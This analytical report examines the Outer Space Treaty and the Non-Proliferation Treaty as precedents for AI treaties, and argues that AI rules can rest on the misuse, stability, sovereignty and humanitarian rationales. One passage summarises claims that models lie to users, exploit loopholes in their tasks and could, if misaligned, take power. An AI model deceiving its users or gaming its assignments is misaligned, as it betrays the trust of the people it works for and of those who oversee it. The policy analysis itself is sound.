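# Treaties that restricted technologies under full human control, and what they imply for AI rules

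## What the treaties are meant to show, and the terms needed to judge them

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define arms control as any agreement between states that controls the research, development, production, fielding or use of a weapon, its features or its means of delivery. Such agreements are uncommon. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, states mostly compete in military technology without any limits. Governments have nonetheless concluded a number of binding treaties since 1945, and this report covers five of them.

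| Treaty | Date | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or elsewhere in space; military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies |
| Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) | 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond the states that had exploded one before 1967 |
| Seabed Treaty | 1971 | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction on or under the ocean floor, beyond a 12-mile coastal zone |
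| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | 1995 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently |

The dates are when states adopted the text or began to sign it. The laser protocol is an annex to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. As Doswald-Beck explains in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, that convention is a framework, and its protocols contain the rules about particular weapons.

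### The argument under examination

Some advocates of an international treaty on AI cite this record as precedent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, invokes earlier arms control and non-proliferation agreements in its preamble. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker cites the NPT and the chemical and biological weapons conventions, but cautions that they show only that states have done partly similar things before, not that an AI treaty would be normal.

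The same precedents can serve a different argument, addressed to people who expect AI systems to do what their owners tell them:

1. States have bound themselves by treaty to restrict nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, weapons in orbit and on the seabed, and blinding lasers.
2. None of these technologies had aims of its own, so no state signed for fear that a weapon would pursue its own ends.
3. States therefore had other reasons, which concerned what people and governments would do with the technology.
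4. Reasons of the same kind could hold for AI systems that obey their owners perfectly.
5. So the case for binding international rules on AI does not need the premise that AI will escape human control.

The conclusion concerns only which premises a case for AI rules needs, so a person could accept it and still think such rules unwise or out of reach. The word "restrict" in step 1 has a weak reading, that states signed a text forbidding something, and a strong reading, that they gave up something they would otherwise have had. Step 4 is an analogy, and could fail even if every historical claim before it is right.

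### Alignment, and why AI treaty proposals lean on it

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. An aligned system may still do terrible things if its owner wants it to, but it will not adopt goals of its own and pursue them against the owner's wishes.

The most detailed proposals for an AI treaty start from the belief that alignment is hard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to cap the scale of AI training and stop the research that leads to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI. Their reasoning begins with the fact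 that an automated training process, rather than an engineer, sets a modern model's hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights. Nobody can read off from these weights why the system made a given choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Developers have also failed at easier versions of the task. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden output, and models exploit loopholes in their assignments and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent this. On this view, the hardest problems will appear only once AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

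Scher and colleagues also list dangers from AI that obeys its users, including cyberattacks, new biological weapons, pressure to strike first in a crisis, and mass surveillance. They think humanity would probably survive these. Their main reason for a halt is the fear that misaligned AI could take power, but they add that people who don't share that fear might support a halt because of the other dangers.

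The five treaties are relevant to that last remark. An alignment-independent rationale is a reason for restricting AI that would still hold if every AI system did what its owner intended. A reader who finds the worries about training unconvincing will not be persuaded by the main argument of Scher and colleagues, but the dangers of AI as a tool remain, and the treaties are evidence of how states have dealt with dangers of that type.

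### What "under human control" means

In the narrow sense used here, a technology is under human control when it has no goals, so that any harm it does traces back to a person's act or neglect, or to a fault in the machinery. A warhead under human control can still detonate by accident, a thief can steal a canister of nerve agent, and an officer can fire without orders. Lamberth and Scharre give a case from August 1940. German bombers strayed off target and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and both governments abandoned the restraint they had shown over each other's cities. The aircraft had no goals and so were under human control throughout, but the German government still did not get what it intended.

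The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* uses the word "control" in another sense, to refer to which government commands the arsenal. In the text published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), Articles I and II forbid states with nuclear weapons from handing over, and other states from receiving, either the weapons or "control over such weapons".

An aligned AI system does not fit the definition exactly. Unlike a canister of gas, an AI agent that breaks into a computer network on its owner's orders is pursuing a goal, but if the agent is aligned, that goal is the owner's. The only similarity the argument depends on is that the danger in both cases lies in what people decide or fail to prevent.

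### Four reasons to restrict a technology

Four rationales cover the reasons that come up in the history of the five treaties. The misuse rationale is that some owner would use the technology to do grave harm on purpose. For example, a government might release nerve gas over a town. The stability rationale is that possessing or deploying the technology would make war or an arms race between states more likely. President Nixon wrote in March 1969 that a seabed agreement would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", according to a history of the negotiations on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

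The sovereignty rationale for restricting a technology is that one state could use it to claim territory or shared areas, or to dominate other states. The Outer Space Treaty, formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, was partly meant to prevent "a new form of colonial competition", according to the history that accompanies the U.S. Department of State's copy. Article II rules out any national claim to the Moon.

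The humanitarian rationale is that a weapon causes suffering out of proportion to its military use, or cannot be used in a way that spares civilians. The blinding laser ban rests mainly on this rationale. A laser that blinds soldiers is not especially likely to start or win a war, and it gives nobody a claim to territory. When the ban took effect in July 1998, the International Committee of the Red Cross linked it to the duty of all states to avoid weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", in a press release reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998).

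Most treaties rest on more than one rationale, and the reasons in a preamble may not be the ones that moved the signatories. *The Purposes of Arms Control* sorts the motives differently, into disarmament, stability and advantage, and uses the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to show how one agreement can serve all three. Preambles leave out advantage, but a state may sign because the limits will hurt a rival more, as when the United States and Britain held Japan to six-tenths of their own naval strength between the world wars. This motive for joining a treaty can accompany any of the four rationales.

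### What makes a treaty binding

The general rules for treaties come from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so calling an agreement a "protocol", "convention" or "treaty" makes no legal difference.

Negotiators first adopt a text, which by default requires the consent of every state that took part in drafting it. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states voting are enough, unless the same majority picks another rule. Disarmament negotiators have often worked by consensus, meaning a text passes only if no state objects. A single government can then hold up a draft until the others weaken it.

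Signature comes next and usually commits a state to little. If a treaty is subject to ratification, signing it expresses willingness to continue the process and creates a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Ratification is the act by which the state consents to be bound, generally after its parliament or other domestic authority has approved. A state that never signed can become bound by accession, if the treaty allows it.

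A treaty becomes binding only when it enters into force, on conditions that its drafters choose. The Outer Space Treaty needed five ratifications, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) needed ratification by the same three governments and forty others. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. States that don't join have no obligations under it unless they consent to them.

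States can also leave treaties. A party to the Outer Space Treaty may withdraw on one year's notice without giving a reason. The NPT requires a party to give three months' notice and state the "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk, but each party decides for itself whether such events have occurred. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

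A "binding" treaty creates a legal obligation, but no police force enforces it. Lamberth and Scharre argue that legal status has little to do with whether arms control works. States broke binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, while the informal Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits missile exports, has had some success. In their view, states comply mostly because of reciprocity, the fear that an enemy will respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre rely on a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always brought violations by the other. Formal treaties still help, in their account, because they make clear what counts as a violation.

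### Stages of restriction and kinds of verification

A rule can apply at any of six stages in a technology's life: research, production, possession, transfer, deployment and use. The NPT applies early. It bars most states from making or acquiring nuclear weapons and bars all parties from supplying nuclear material to those states unless inspectors can account for it. Arms limitation treaties such as New START, between the United States and Russia, let each side own the weapons but cap the number. The Outer Space and Seabed treaties restrict deployment, so a party may keep a warhead on land that it may not put in orbit. The laser protocol covers transfer and use. Under an early restriction, a state that cheats has more steps left before it has a usable weapon, but the rule also restricts more of civilian industry and science.

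Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. The most intrusive kind is inspection by an international body. The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material in peaceful use does not go into weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has inspectors. Other treaties leave the checking to the parties. The Outer Space Treaty opens stations on the Moon to visits from other parties on a reciprocal basis. *Seabed Treaty*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a series of steps that starts with observing another state's activities at sea, may go on to agreed inspections, and ends with a complaint to the UN Security Council.

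Governments also monitor compliance remotely, using their own satellites, sensors and other methods, known as national technical means. The two superpowers relied on these for the missile agreements of the 1970s. Some treaties have less demanding verification, such as the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which require members to report on the destruction of their stocks but involve no formal inspections.

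The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, identify a trade-off. The openness that reassures a rival about a state's compliance may also show the rival where to strike.

### Four tests of outcome

CNAS counts arms control as successful when it restrains what states develop, build, deploy or use, and treats success as a matter of degree. This definition is a sensible start, but it combines outcomes that can occur separately, so four separate tests are more useful.

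A treaty's membership is the set of states that have joined it. Which states join matters more than how many. CNAS cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who points out that a ban is hard to call successful if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon do not.

Compliance is whether members do what they promised. Perfect compliance is rare. Lamberth and Scharre name the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of the most effective agreements, but they note that it has had violators.

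Effect is the difference between what states did and what they would have done without the treaty. Political scientists call this the depth of cooperation. It is the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, and membership and compliance figures can mislead. A government that had already decided not to build a weapon gives up nothing by signing, so its later compliance is weak evidence that the treaty changed its behaviour. This is a real risk in judging the five treaties, since Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable. The best evidence of effect is a state that stopped despite having the weapon, a programme to build it, or good reason to want it.

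A restraint is durable if it lasts when technology or politics changes. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles both held for a time and then collapsed.

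## The Outer Space Treaty (1967)

The Outer Space Treaty is the oldest of the five treaties, and its record looks good. More than 110 states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China. There is no public evidence that any state has stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit or claimed part of the Moon. It is unclear how much of this restraint the treaty caused, because many American officials thought orbital bombs were a bad idea years before their government promised not to deploy them.

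### Why Washington and Moscow agreed

In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. Buono (2025), in *The Cosmic Bomb*, a chapter of a history of American space policy, writes that streetlights went out and telephones stopped working in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, which wore out the solar cells of satellites that passed through them. Buono names six damaged satellites, including a Soviet one and Britain's first. Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, counts eight damaged satellites out of the 24 then in orbit.

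The test was informative for the Pentagon, which had wanted to know whether nuclear explosions could disable enemy missiles and satellites. But the radiation damaged American satellites as well as foreign ones. Less than a month later, President Kennedy asked his officials whether more such tests would endanger astronauts and the planned Moon landing.

Porteous traces the Outer Space Treaty to this experience, but the experience led more directly to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in space, in the atmosphere and under water. A test ban does not stop a state from keeping an unexploded bomb in orbit, and the two governments had further reasons to ban that too.

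Orbital bombs had little military value compared with missiles. Lifting a warhead into orbit takes more rocket power than sending it directly to a target, and a warhead brought down from orbit is less accurate. In a 1955 report quoted by Buono, Eisenhower's National Security Council concluded that satellites would "always be a poor choice" for attacking targets on Earth. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said publicly in September 1962 that putting nuclear weapons in orbit was not a rational strategy for the foreseeable future.

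Not everyone agreed. The Air Force studied orbital bombers from 1958 on, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that technical progress might make them competitive with missiles launched from land or submarines. Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of arms control, thought a few orbital bombers might be useful because they would make a surprise attack on the United States look riskier.

Officials also feared an expensive new arms race. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which advised Kennedy, described a cycle in which one side deploys a weapon, the other builds something to counter it, and the first modifies the weapon to get around the counter. If either side fell behind, deterrence could fail. This concern about stability applies even to a weapon that neither side much wants. An early 1960s planning paper in the State Department's historical records recommended that the United States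 keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit on the condition that the Soviet Union did the same.

The United States had another motive, not stated in the treaty's preamble, which was to gain acceptance for its spy satellites. They were its best source of information about Soviet missiles, but the Soviet Union had long called such overflights illegal. Banning bombs in orbit helped establish that some military satellites were acceptable and others were not. Buono regards Soviet acquiescence in spy satellites as the biggest American gain from the negotiation. The Soviet Union had useful spy satellites of its own by 1963, which made the concession easier.

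### From the 1963 resolution to the treaty

For several years the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree about inspection. In 1960 Eisenhower proposed a ban on condition that the United Nations verify it. The Soviet Union would not discuss space separately from other disarmament questions, and wanted the United States to close its missile bases abroad. In 1962 a committee of American officials advised Kennedy to oppose any ban without inspections, although some of its members worried that foreign inspectors would discover the secrets of the spy satellite programme.

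Kennedy asked whether each side could instead watch the other with its own equipment. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 192* (Kaysen, 1962) recorded Kennedy's approval of new proposals on 2 October. Two weeks later, with the Cuban missile crisis under way, Soviet diplomats replied that the American bases would have to be removed first.

The Soviet position changed after the test ban. Porteous reports that in September 1963 a Soviet diplomat told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been wary of inspection, and that Garthoff assured him the United States would not insist on it. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko then announced at the United Nations that his government was ready for a ban. On 17 October the General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1884, which called on all states to keep nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction out of orbit and off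 celestial bodies. In December it adopted Resolution 1962, which declared that no state could appropriate any part of space.

Neither resolution was legally binding. *A Celestial Magna Carta* (Buono, 2025) explains that advances in spaceflight made a binding agreement seem urgent. In early 1966 a Soviet probe made the first soft landing on the Moon, and an American one followed within months. State Department lawyers feared that astronauts would reach the Moon before there was any agreement on territorial claims. Neither government could be sure of getting there first, so each had reason to give up its own claim if the other did the same.

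President Johnson proposed a treaty in May 1966, and the United States and the Soviet Union both submitted drafts on 16 June. The American draft dealt only with the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the Americans accepted the Soviet proposal to cover all of space. Arthur Goldberg, who negotiated for the United States, later estimated that the drafts were in 80 percent agreement from the start.

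Two disputes delayed agreement on the rest of the treaty. The Americans wanted access to bases on the Moon at all times, while the Soviets wanted visits only by reciprocal arrangement. The Soviets also wanted any country that hosted a satellite-tracking station for one party to offer the same to every other party. The Soviets eventually dropped their demand about tracking stations, and the Americans accepted reciprocity and advance notice for visits. The General Assembly endorsed the text in December 1966. The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October.

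### What Articles II and IV forbid

Article II, as printed in the State Department's *Outer Space Treaty*, is a single sentence. It provides that outer space "is not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", by "use or occupation", or by "any other means". A state therefore cannot gain title to lunar ground by planting a flag or by running a base there for fifty years. The last phrase extends the ban to methods the drafters had not foreseen.

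Article II writes the sovereignty rationale into law. It restricts no particular machine, and it would make sense even if nobody had ever thought of putting a weapon in space. It leaves open whether someone who mines lunar ice or metal may own it. It also refers only to "national" appropriation, a gap that Article VI partly closes by making each state responsible for its private companies in space and requiring it to authorise and supervise them.

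The first paragraph of Article IV contains three promises about nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction:

- Parties will not place objects carrying them in orbit around the Earth.
- Parties will not install them on celestial bodies.
- Parties will not station them in space "in any other manner", which covers, for example, an orbit around the Sun.

The treaty doesn't define "weapons of mass destruction". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, states commonly take the term to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Missiles carrying such warheads may still travel through space, according to the same summary. An intercontinental missile leaves the atmosphere on the way to its target but falls back to Earth without entering orbit. If the ban had covered missiles in flight, it would have outlawed the main weapons of both superpowers.

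Conventional weapons in orbit are also legal, although India's delegation objected during the negotiations and called the omission "disastrous". Weapons that attack satellites from the ground are legal too, because nobody places them in orbit. The United States was developing two such systems in the 1960s, both with nuclear warheads. One used modified Nike Zeus missiles and could reach only low satellites, while the other used Thor rockets and, as Porteous notes, needed 36 hours of tracking data before launch. Article IX requires a state only to consult others before an activity that could harmfully interfere with their peaceful use of space.

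The second paragraph of Article IV is stricter, but it applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. States may use these "exclusively for peaceful purposes". They may not build military bases or fortifications there, test weapons of any type, or hold military manoeuvres. Soldiers may take part in scientific research, and any equipment needed for peaceful exploration is allowed. The paragraph doesn't mention the space between celestial bodies, so it doesn't prohibit spy satellites or conventional weapons tests in Earth orbit.

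The 1971 ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed copied Article IV's approach of restricting deployment in certain places.

### Checking compliance

The treaty's most intrusive verification rule is the right to visit stations on the Moon, where nobody had a station in 1967. No article gives anyone access to satellites in Earth orbit, where a violation was most likely. Under Article X, a party may ask to observe another's launches, but the two states must agree on the terms. Under Article XI, states agree to publish information about their space activities as far as "feasible and practicable".

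Both governments wanted a treaty that did not require access to satellites. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, which draws on Johnson administration records, reports that American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if such access became a requirement. Each side would have to rely on its own national technical means, which in 1966 could not fully verify compliance. American radar could detect a satellite, but the Joint Chiefs pointed out that the United States could not tell whether it carried a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon had planned a non-nuclear interceptor, Program 922, that could have flown close to a satellite with a detector for nuclear material. The program lost its funding during the Vietnam War, and the interceptor never flew.

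The administration told the Joint Chiefs that one bomb in orbit would not upset the strategic balance, since each side already had enough missiles to destroy the other. A useful orbital force would need many warheads, launches and ground stations, which a state could hardly hide. The administration considered weak verification acceptable because a violation small enough to escape detection would be too small to matter.

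This argument holds for bombs aimed at cities or airfields, where the number of bombs matters, but not for a bomb meant to destroy satellites, because Starfish Prime had shown that a single explosion can damage a large share of them.

### The fractional orbital bombardment system

On 3 November 1967, less than a month after the treaty entered into force, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a weapon that seemed designed to get around it. In *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, McNamara (1967) called the weapon a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) and explained how it worked.

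An ordinary intercontinental missile follows an arc that peaks about 800 miles above the Earth. A FOBS missile puts its warhead into an orbit only about 100 miles up. Before the warhead completes an orbit, a rocket engine fires against the direction of travel, and the warhead drops towards its target. Some of these low paths would pass under the American early warning radars, and others could approach from the south, which the radars did not cover. Nobody could work out the target until the engine fired, roughly three minutes before impact.

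In return the Soviets had to accept a smaller warhead and much worse accuracy. McNamara said FOBS could not reliably destroy missiles in their silos. He thought it was probably meant to hit American bombers before they could take off, and he expected a new type of radar to restore about fifteen minutes of warning. The United States had considered building a FOBS years earlier and decided against it.

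According to The Space Review, McNamara argued that the tests did not violate Article IV because the test vehicles carried no nuclear warhead and came down before completing a full orbit, and because the treaty did not prohibit developing a weapon.

The argument about full orbits is the weakest of the three. Article IV refers to placing objects "in orbit" but sets no minimum time they must stay there. State Department officials made this point internally, but the White House overruled them. The department later went further than McNamara and held that even a test with a live warhead would have been legal, because the treaty's drafters had in mind weapons stationed in orbit for long periods. McNamara, however, told reporters that sending the weapon around the Earth several times would violate an agreement the Soviets had entered into.

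The lenient reading also suited American policy. The United States needed Soviet help to finish the much more important Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it had little to gain from a public quarrel over an inferior weapon. An adviser on the National Security Council warned that a charge the United States could not prove would make the Outer Space Treaty look like a propaganda tool. The tests had not come as a complete surprise either. Hughes (1967), in *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)*, had reported on them to the Secretary of State on 14 August, eight weeks before the United States finished ratifying the Outer Space Treaty.

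According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*, the Soviet Union first deployed the system in 1968 and maintained that a weapon that never completed an orbit complied with the letter of the treaty. Buono writes that Moscow gave up the programme within twenty years without having put a warhead in orbit. The ban held in this first test, but partly because the United States interpreted it as allowing the weapon.

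That interpretation has lasted. In 2018 President Putin presented a new missile, the Sarmat, with an animation of it flying to its target by the southern route. The State Department accused Russia of violating a different treaty but did not mention Article IV. China tested a fractional orbital system with a gliding warhead in 2021.

### The alleged Russian weapon and other current disputes

In 2024 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for destroying satellites, in violation of the treaty. Putin denied it. Porteous points out that the treaty offers no way to settle such a dispute, since the evidence comes from American intelligence and Russia rejects it.

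If the allegation is true, many satellites could be at risk. About 90 percent now fly in low orbits, and most belong to companies that have saved money by not shielding them against radiation. Porteous cites a study by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which found that one small nuclear explosion at high altitude could disable every unshielded satellite in low orbit within weeks to months.

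The legal position is less clear than Sullivan's statement suggests. On McNamara's reading, Russia would violate Article IV only by putting a nuclear anti-satellite weapon in orbit, not by developing one. Article IV would not cover a nuclear missile kept on the ground and fired at satellites in wartime, just as it did not cover the American systems of the 1960s.

In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a UN Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it, arguing that the text should have covered weapons of every kind. Russia is still bound by the treaty, but its veto shows how little the Council can do when the state under suspicion is a permanent member.

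Porteous wants inspection satellites that would approach a suspect object and scan it for nuclear material, and argues that the obstacles are now political rather than technical. That may be too optimistic, because radiation from a warhead weakens with the square of the distance. An inspection satellite would have to fly very close, and the owner of a military satellite might mistake the approach for an attack.

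Article IV also does not prohibit missile interceptors in orbit, as long as they carry no nuclear warheads. India complained about this gap in 1966, and it means that a state could start an arms race in orbit without breaking the treaty. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a missile shield, later named Golden Dome, that is to include interceptors based in orbit.

The argument over mining concerns Article II. Developing countries wanted the wealth of space shared, while the United States and the Soviet Union insisted on a right to exploit it. Buono blames this conflict for the failure of the 1979 Moon Treaty. Since 2015, American law has allowed citizens to own what they extract in space. The Artemis Accords, principles that the United States launched with seven partners in 2020, state that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. Critics reply that a company with sole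 control of a mine has appropriated the site by using it. In *Governing Outer Space*, Sandler (2025) notes that the Accords are not binding and do not include all the major space powers, and considers a new treaty politically unrealistic.

### How much the treaty changed

Many observers have thought the treaty changed very little. Newspapers said so as soon as the text appeared, and the *Chicago Tribune* wrote that there was nothing to gain from a military base on the Moon. The historian Walter McDougall later called it "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space.

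The negotiations support this view, since the final text left out proposals that would have required the superpowers to give something up. India failed to get conventional weapons included, and nothing came of a proposal by Liberia's president, William Tubman, to halt space exploration for up to ten years. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs assured the Senate that the treaty would not hold back American military activity in space and would probably lead to more of it. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to none.

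The claim that neither side wanted orbital weapons can mean two things. A government may have no use for a weapon whatever its rival does, in which case a ban has no effect. Or it may prefer that nobody has the weapon but feel compelled to build it because its rival might, in which case a mutual promise can prevent a race that both would regret. The American record fits the second meaning better. The Air Force's strongest argument for orbital bombers was that the Soviets were probably building them, and Gilpatric warned that nothing would encourage a Soviet programme more than an American one. The Soviets had begun work on a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) in 1961, so they had the rockets for a full orbital weapon if they had wanted one.

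Even so, most of this reassurance came from the 1963 resolution, which was not binding. The clearest sign that the treaty itself added something is from June 1967, when the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon was planning a missile defence with nuclear warheads in orbit. State Department lawyers concluded that such a system would violate Article IV, partly because nobody could distinguish a defensive warhead from an offensive one. The Joint Chiefs had earlier tried to preserve the option of this kind of defence. This is one case, and the Pentagon might never have built the system, but the treaty ruled out something that part of a government wanted.

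The effect of Article II is harder to judge. Neither superpower is on record as planning to annex the Moon, so the article may have prevented nothing. It did settle whether countries could claim territory on the Moon before anyone landed there, when no government yet had territory to defend. According to The Space Review, many international lawyers now consider the treaty's basic rules so well observed that they bind even states that never joined.

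### Verity Harding's argument

Verity Harding, a Cambridge fellow and researcher at the AI company DeepMind, has used this history to argue that international rules on AI are possible. Quartz summarises a blog post in which she points out that the superpowers reached agreement when the world was at least as dangerous as it is today. She also praises the negotiators for settling what they could and leaving the rest, which meant that a legal framework was in place when astronauts reached the Moon in 1969. Her argument applies even if AI systems remain under human control, as rockets did when the treaty was agreed.

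Harding is right that the treaty was signed during a period of hostility between the superpowers. The United States was fighting in Vietnam against a government that Moscow supported, and the Cuban missile crisis had happened less than five years earlier. The hostility even helped. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted a quick treaty partly to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite Vietnam, and the fright over Cuba had earlier made both sides more willing to negotiate. The treaty is evidence that rivals can agree to binding limits even when relations are bad.

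The treaty does not show that rivals will give up something they value. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in part because bombs in orbit were worth so little to them, and they kept their missiles, spy satellites and anti-satellite programmes. They also agreed before anyone had deployed such bombs or set foot on the Moon. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation, whom Quartz also interviewed, objects that businesses already use AI everywhere, so rules for it would come much later in the technology's development. He adds that any fixed text would soon be out of date, and he wants a standing body that can revise the rules. The Outer Space Treaty has no such body. Its parties can amend it, but an amendment binds only the states that accept it, and governments are still arguing over mining and orbital weapons under the 1967 text.

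## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)

The NPT restricted a weapon that many governments wanted, or at least wanted the option to build, whereas the Outer Space Treaty restricted weapons that neither superpower much wanted. The NPT also required most of its members to let foreign inspectors into their nuclear plants, and some proposals for governing AI are modeled on that inspectorate. Today 191 states belong to the treaty and nine states have nuclear weapons.

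### Why the superpowers wanted a treaty

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear policy at Longview Philanthropy, explains in the magazine Asterisk that the forecast drew on a secret study by Defense Secretary McNamara. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. After that, he thought, the cost of a weapon might fall by a factor of two to five, and many more countries could follow. Most forecasters of the period were as pessimistic. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to build the bomb had yet resisted doing so.

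The superpowers' objections to the spread of nuclear weapons combined the stability rationale with a selfish wish to keep their lead. A state with its own bomb is harder to coerce, so each new nuclear state reduced that lead. A committee under former Pentagon official Roswell Gilpatric told President Johnson in January 1965 that American influence would shrink as more countries acquired nuclear weapons. It also expected strong pressure for the United States to retreat into isolation to stay out of other countries' nuclear wars. Kennedy had warned of a similar danger in a televised speech in July 1963, saying that the great powers would have to involve themselves in otherwise local conflicts.

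The Soviet government's most specific fear was that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make them on its own territory, but in the early 1960s the United States promoted the Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, with crews from several allied countries. The Soviet government would not accept a treaty that allowed such a fleet. The United States gave up the plan, and by the end of 1966 the two sides had largely agreed on the treaty's first two articles. These articles ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to alliances as well as states, but the United States interprets them as allowing American bombs on allied soil under American guard.

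Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, rather than either superpower, came up with the idea of a treaty. He began to press for one at the United Nations in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted the Irish resolution in December 1961. Resolution 1665 called for an agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would not hand over control of them or pass on the information needed to make them, and other states would not make them or acquire control of them. Articles I and II of the NPT follow this plan closely.

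The other states noticed that such an agreement would require very little of the nuclear powers. The identical drafts that the superpowers submitted at Geneva in August 1967 had no article on disarmament. Mexico and other non-nuclear states wanted one, along with a right to civilian nuclear technology. Some also wanted a guarantee against nuclear attack. The final treaty includes a right to civilian technology and a disarmament article with no deadline, but the guarantee appeared only in a vague Security Council resolution. India, which had asked for more, never joined the treaty.

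### Accidental and unauthorised use

Concern about losing control of nuclear weapons played some part in the NPT's history. Officials worried a good deal that a weapon might go off by mistake, or on the orders of someone with no authority to give them. But no government supported the treaty because it thought a warhead might act on goals of its own.

President Kennedy told the United Nations in September 1961 that nuclear war could come "by accident or miscalculation or by madness", and in a 1963 speech he named accidental war as one of the dangers that would grow as the weapons spread. Earlier events gave grounds for this fear. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and one of them completed most of the steps needed to explode. A few weeks before that, members of a congressional committee had toured NATO bases and found allied aircraft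 on alert with American nuclear weapons, in some places with a single American sentry to stop a take-off. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American weapons in Europe.

The NPT contains little about accidental nuclear war. Its preamble states that the spread of nuclear weapons "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war", without distinguishing accidental from deliberate war. No article requires locks or safer command arrangements for existing arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed the risk of accidents separately, through the 1963 hotline and a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Fear of accidents was a supporting reason to want fewer nuclear states, but the bargaining at Geneva was mostly about West Germany, inspection and disarmament.

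The fear of accidents is a reason to restrict AI whether or not it is aligned, since a system that shares its owner's aims can still malfunction or have a careless operator. But the history also shows that governments in the past did not fear only each other, so the contrast with the present, when some people also fear the machines, is less clear. The subject has since returned in a new form. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft of that year's conference document referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, but a later draft omitted the reference.

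### The bargain

| Article | Whom it binds | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | They may not transfer nuclear weapons or control over them, or help non-nuclear states to make them |
| II | All other members | They may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | All other members; exporters | Non-nuclear members accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material; every member exports such material to non-nuclear states only under safeguards |
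| IV | All members | Each has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others should do so |
| VI | All members | They must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
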